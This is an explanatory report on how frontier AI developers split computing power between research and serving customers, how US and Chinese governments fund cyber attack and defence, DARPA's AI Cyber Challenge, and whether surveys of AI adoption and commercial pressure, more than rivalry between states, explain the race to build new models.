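Those five are OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest includes chips that cloud companies rent to other businesses, so a leading developer's budget is a poor guide to how a whole country uses its chips.

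### Why the same chips can do both jobs

Training a model and running it both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. In training, the chips run the model on an example, measure the error and adjust the weights, then repeat this many times. To answer a customer, the chips only run the model. A growing part of training also consists of running the model, because developers have it attempt tasks and then reinforce the successful attempts.

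Chips that serve customers cannot always be used for training or research. A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's request. Some of the chips that serve customers also belong to cloud companies that sell access to a developer's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not be able to move those chips to research.

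The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This growth makes wide deployment possible, but it is weak evidence that countries prefer deployment to building frontier AI, because developers can use the same capacity to run agents for their own research.

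Chips are scarce, so companies have to choose between using them for research and using them to serve customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and would still fall short of demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for models' output was growing much faster than supply. A developer that keeps chips for research is therefore probably turning away some business.

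Outsiders could follow this choice much more closely if companies reported it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips do, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an auditor to check. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. The hard part is classifying the jobs. For example, a conversation with a customer counts as service, but the company may later train a model on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how developers allocate computing power, and gives a first set of the company's own figures.

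### Public spending on attack and defence

Governments spend far less on cyber security than companies spend on AI. For the 2025 financial year the Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for its work in cyberspace, roughly half of it to protect its own networks. Most of the rest was for cyber operations, both offensive and defensive. CISA, the civilian agency that advises hospitals and utilities, had a budget of about $3 billion.

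American budget decisions in 2025 favoured cyber attack over defence. A tax and spending law passed that July set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations by the American military's Indo-Pacific command, whose region includes China. It also gave $250 million to expand AI use at Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. In its budget request for 2026, the administration proposed cutting nearly $500 million and about a thousand posts from CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.

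Rivalry with China is a likely reason for the offensive money, given the choice of region. But that money is spread over several years, at perhaps $250 million a year, and a budget request is only a proposal. Money for attack also does not necessarily favour frontier models, since Cyber Command could spend it on people, equipment or older models. The figures support the narrower claim that rivalry draws public money towards attack and away from the agency best placed to help ordinary organisations.

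*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress pay for work on open-source software and help for small businesses and local utilities. It also recommends that CISA design a national system for tracking break-ins, and that a new research centre run the routine parts. The president's order of 2 June provided no new money for such help.

No similar comparison is possible for China. Its government publishes a single total for defence, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, without saying how much goes to cyber forces, and the budget of the Ministry of State Security is secret. China might spend more on cyberattack than the United States, or much less.

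### A contest to spread defensive tools

One public programme was meant from the start to spread defensive AI. In August 2023 DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and teams scored more for a working patch than for finding a flaw. Finalists had to publish their systems for anyone to use.

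About forty teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, where one system found the SQLite flaw that Meserole later described to Congress. Seven teams went through to the final a year later. Their systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

The contest's systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, whereas maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026. This comparison makes the contest's results look better than they were, because its judges accepted a patch if it passed their tests, but a maintainer has to be confident that a patch will not break anything for millions of users.

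DARPA and its partner, a health research agency, offered $29.5 million in contest prizes, less than a third of the value of the credits that Anthropic promised to Project Glasswing. After the final, they added $1.4 million, about 5% of the prize money, to help teams fit their systems into real infrastructure. The contest was a good way to produce tools, but it left others to pay most of the cost of adopting them. CSIS reports that AI defences have so far worked best in trials and controlled settings. It also cites a warning that more than a tenth of AI-generated code introduces new flaws, which would give defenders more to repair.

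Publishing the systems also helped attackers. DARPA accepted that risk in 2025, when the tools were much weaker than Mythos. Publishing the best systems of late 2026 would be harder to justify.

### Who uses AI, and what the surveys count

The Pentagon has deployed AI faster than most civilian organisations. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. More than a million people used it within about two months.

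That figure counts anyone who has tried the site even once, so it does not measure how far military work depends on AI. Still, the programme is evidence against the idea that rivalry makes a government neglect wide use. The Pentagon had strategic reasons for the programme and could act quickly because it employs most of the intended users, as the British air force did with radar. It also bought existing models, so it could favour wide use without giving up frontier development. The Chinese armed forces have also bought AI systems, including some based on DeepSeek's models, but publish no comparable number of users.

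Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share rose to about 17%. Most of that increase came from the new question. Both versions count firms equally regardless of size, and treat a firm with one occasional user the same as one that relies heavily on AI.

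China's internet information centre reported 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, about 43% of the population. This is not comparable with the 17% figure for American firms, because it counts individuals, including those who use a chatbot only at home.

A 2024 survey of business leaders by the software company SAS asked the same questions in China and the United States. In China, 83% of respondents' organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States, but only 19% had fully implemented it, compared with 24% in the United States. Which country led therefore depended on how adoption was defined, at least among the fairly large organisations that such surveys reach. Both countries have changed a great deal since then, so the survey is weaker evidence of which one leads now.

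Figures on AI use by public bodies are weaker still. American federal departments listed more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, but the list counts a small trial and a national system as one use each. Many Chinese cities and ministries announced in early 2025 that they had installed DeepSeek's models, but these announcements don't show whether officials use them. China does not appear to publish a national list like the American one.

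These surveys do not show that either country has neglected adoption to pursue the frontier. They also do not show that China is ahead in diffusion, although its AI Plus targets might suggest that it would be. None of them records whether organisations use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, the use that matters most for cyber security.

### What companies would have done without rivalry

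Most of the money in frontier AI is private, so even a strong preference for building frontier AI over deploying it widely may have little to do with states. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with nuclear technology. The American government built the atomic bomb first and let companies build power stations later. With AI, companies took the lead while people were still discovering what the technology could do and how dangerous it was.

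Direct public funding is small compared with private spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, so the full value of its contract would cover 0.4% of that.

Ordinary customers provide a much larger incentive to build new models. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some customers may move to whatever is newest, and might have stayed with an older model if nothing better had appeared. But another American company would probably have offered them something better. A developer that stopped building new models could lose much of its income to American competitors within a year.

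AI may also strengthen the commercial case for research by making researchers more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI doubles a company's effective research labour, counting both human and AI work, and the computing power available for R&D stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. Each extra chip also becomes 46% more useful, because the researchers have more ideas to test on it. If chip prices and the value of progress stay the same, the company gains by buying more chips until its computing power has doubled too, at which point progress is twice as fast as it was at the start. On this account, a company would spend more on research as its models improved, even without a foreign rival.

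The exponents are estimates, and chips are too scarce for a company to buy as many as it wants. But Anthropic's plans are consistent with the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up AI research, along with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals, which are companies rather than states. The warning may be somewhat overdrawn, since a prospectus has to list dangers to the business.

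Commercial pressure also favours wide use. According to Kahn, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing in the coming years, and it must pay much of that however many customers it has. In June 2026 its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future purchases. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to meet its obligations. It cannot earn that from a short list of approved defenders. Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, so the pressure to sell is growing.

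Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Rivalry between states does not easily explain this difference, because both companies have the same government and the same Chinese competitors. Rivalry could still explain part of the growth they share.

Rivalry between states may matter most by changing what the government permits. Fear of China has helped companies argue for lighter rules, and export controls leave more of the best chips for American buyers. CSIS notes that the Trump administration sees competition with China as existential. CSIS considers this view unproven, and some large technology companies do not share it. With less rivalry between states, the companies would probably still have raced each other, but perhaps with fewer chips and more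 rules.

The timing of changes in spending could help distinguish rivalry between states from commercial motives. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish every two weeks how they divide their computing power. If the share for research jumped after a strong Chinese model appeared but not after an equally strong American one, that would suggest rivalry between states was the cause. The evidence would still be ambiguous, because a model like Kimi K3 competes for the same customers as Claude and GPT. A better test would be a Chinese advance that did not threaten any company's sales, such as a secret military system that American officials revealed. A company with purely commercial motives would have little reason to respond to that unless the government paid it to.
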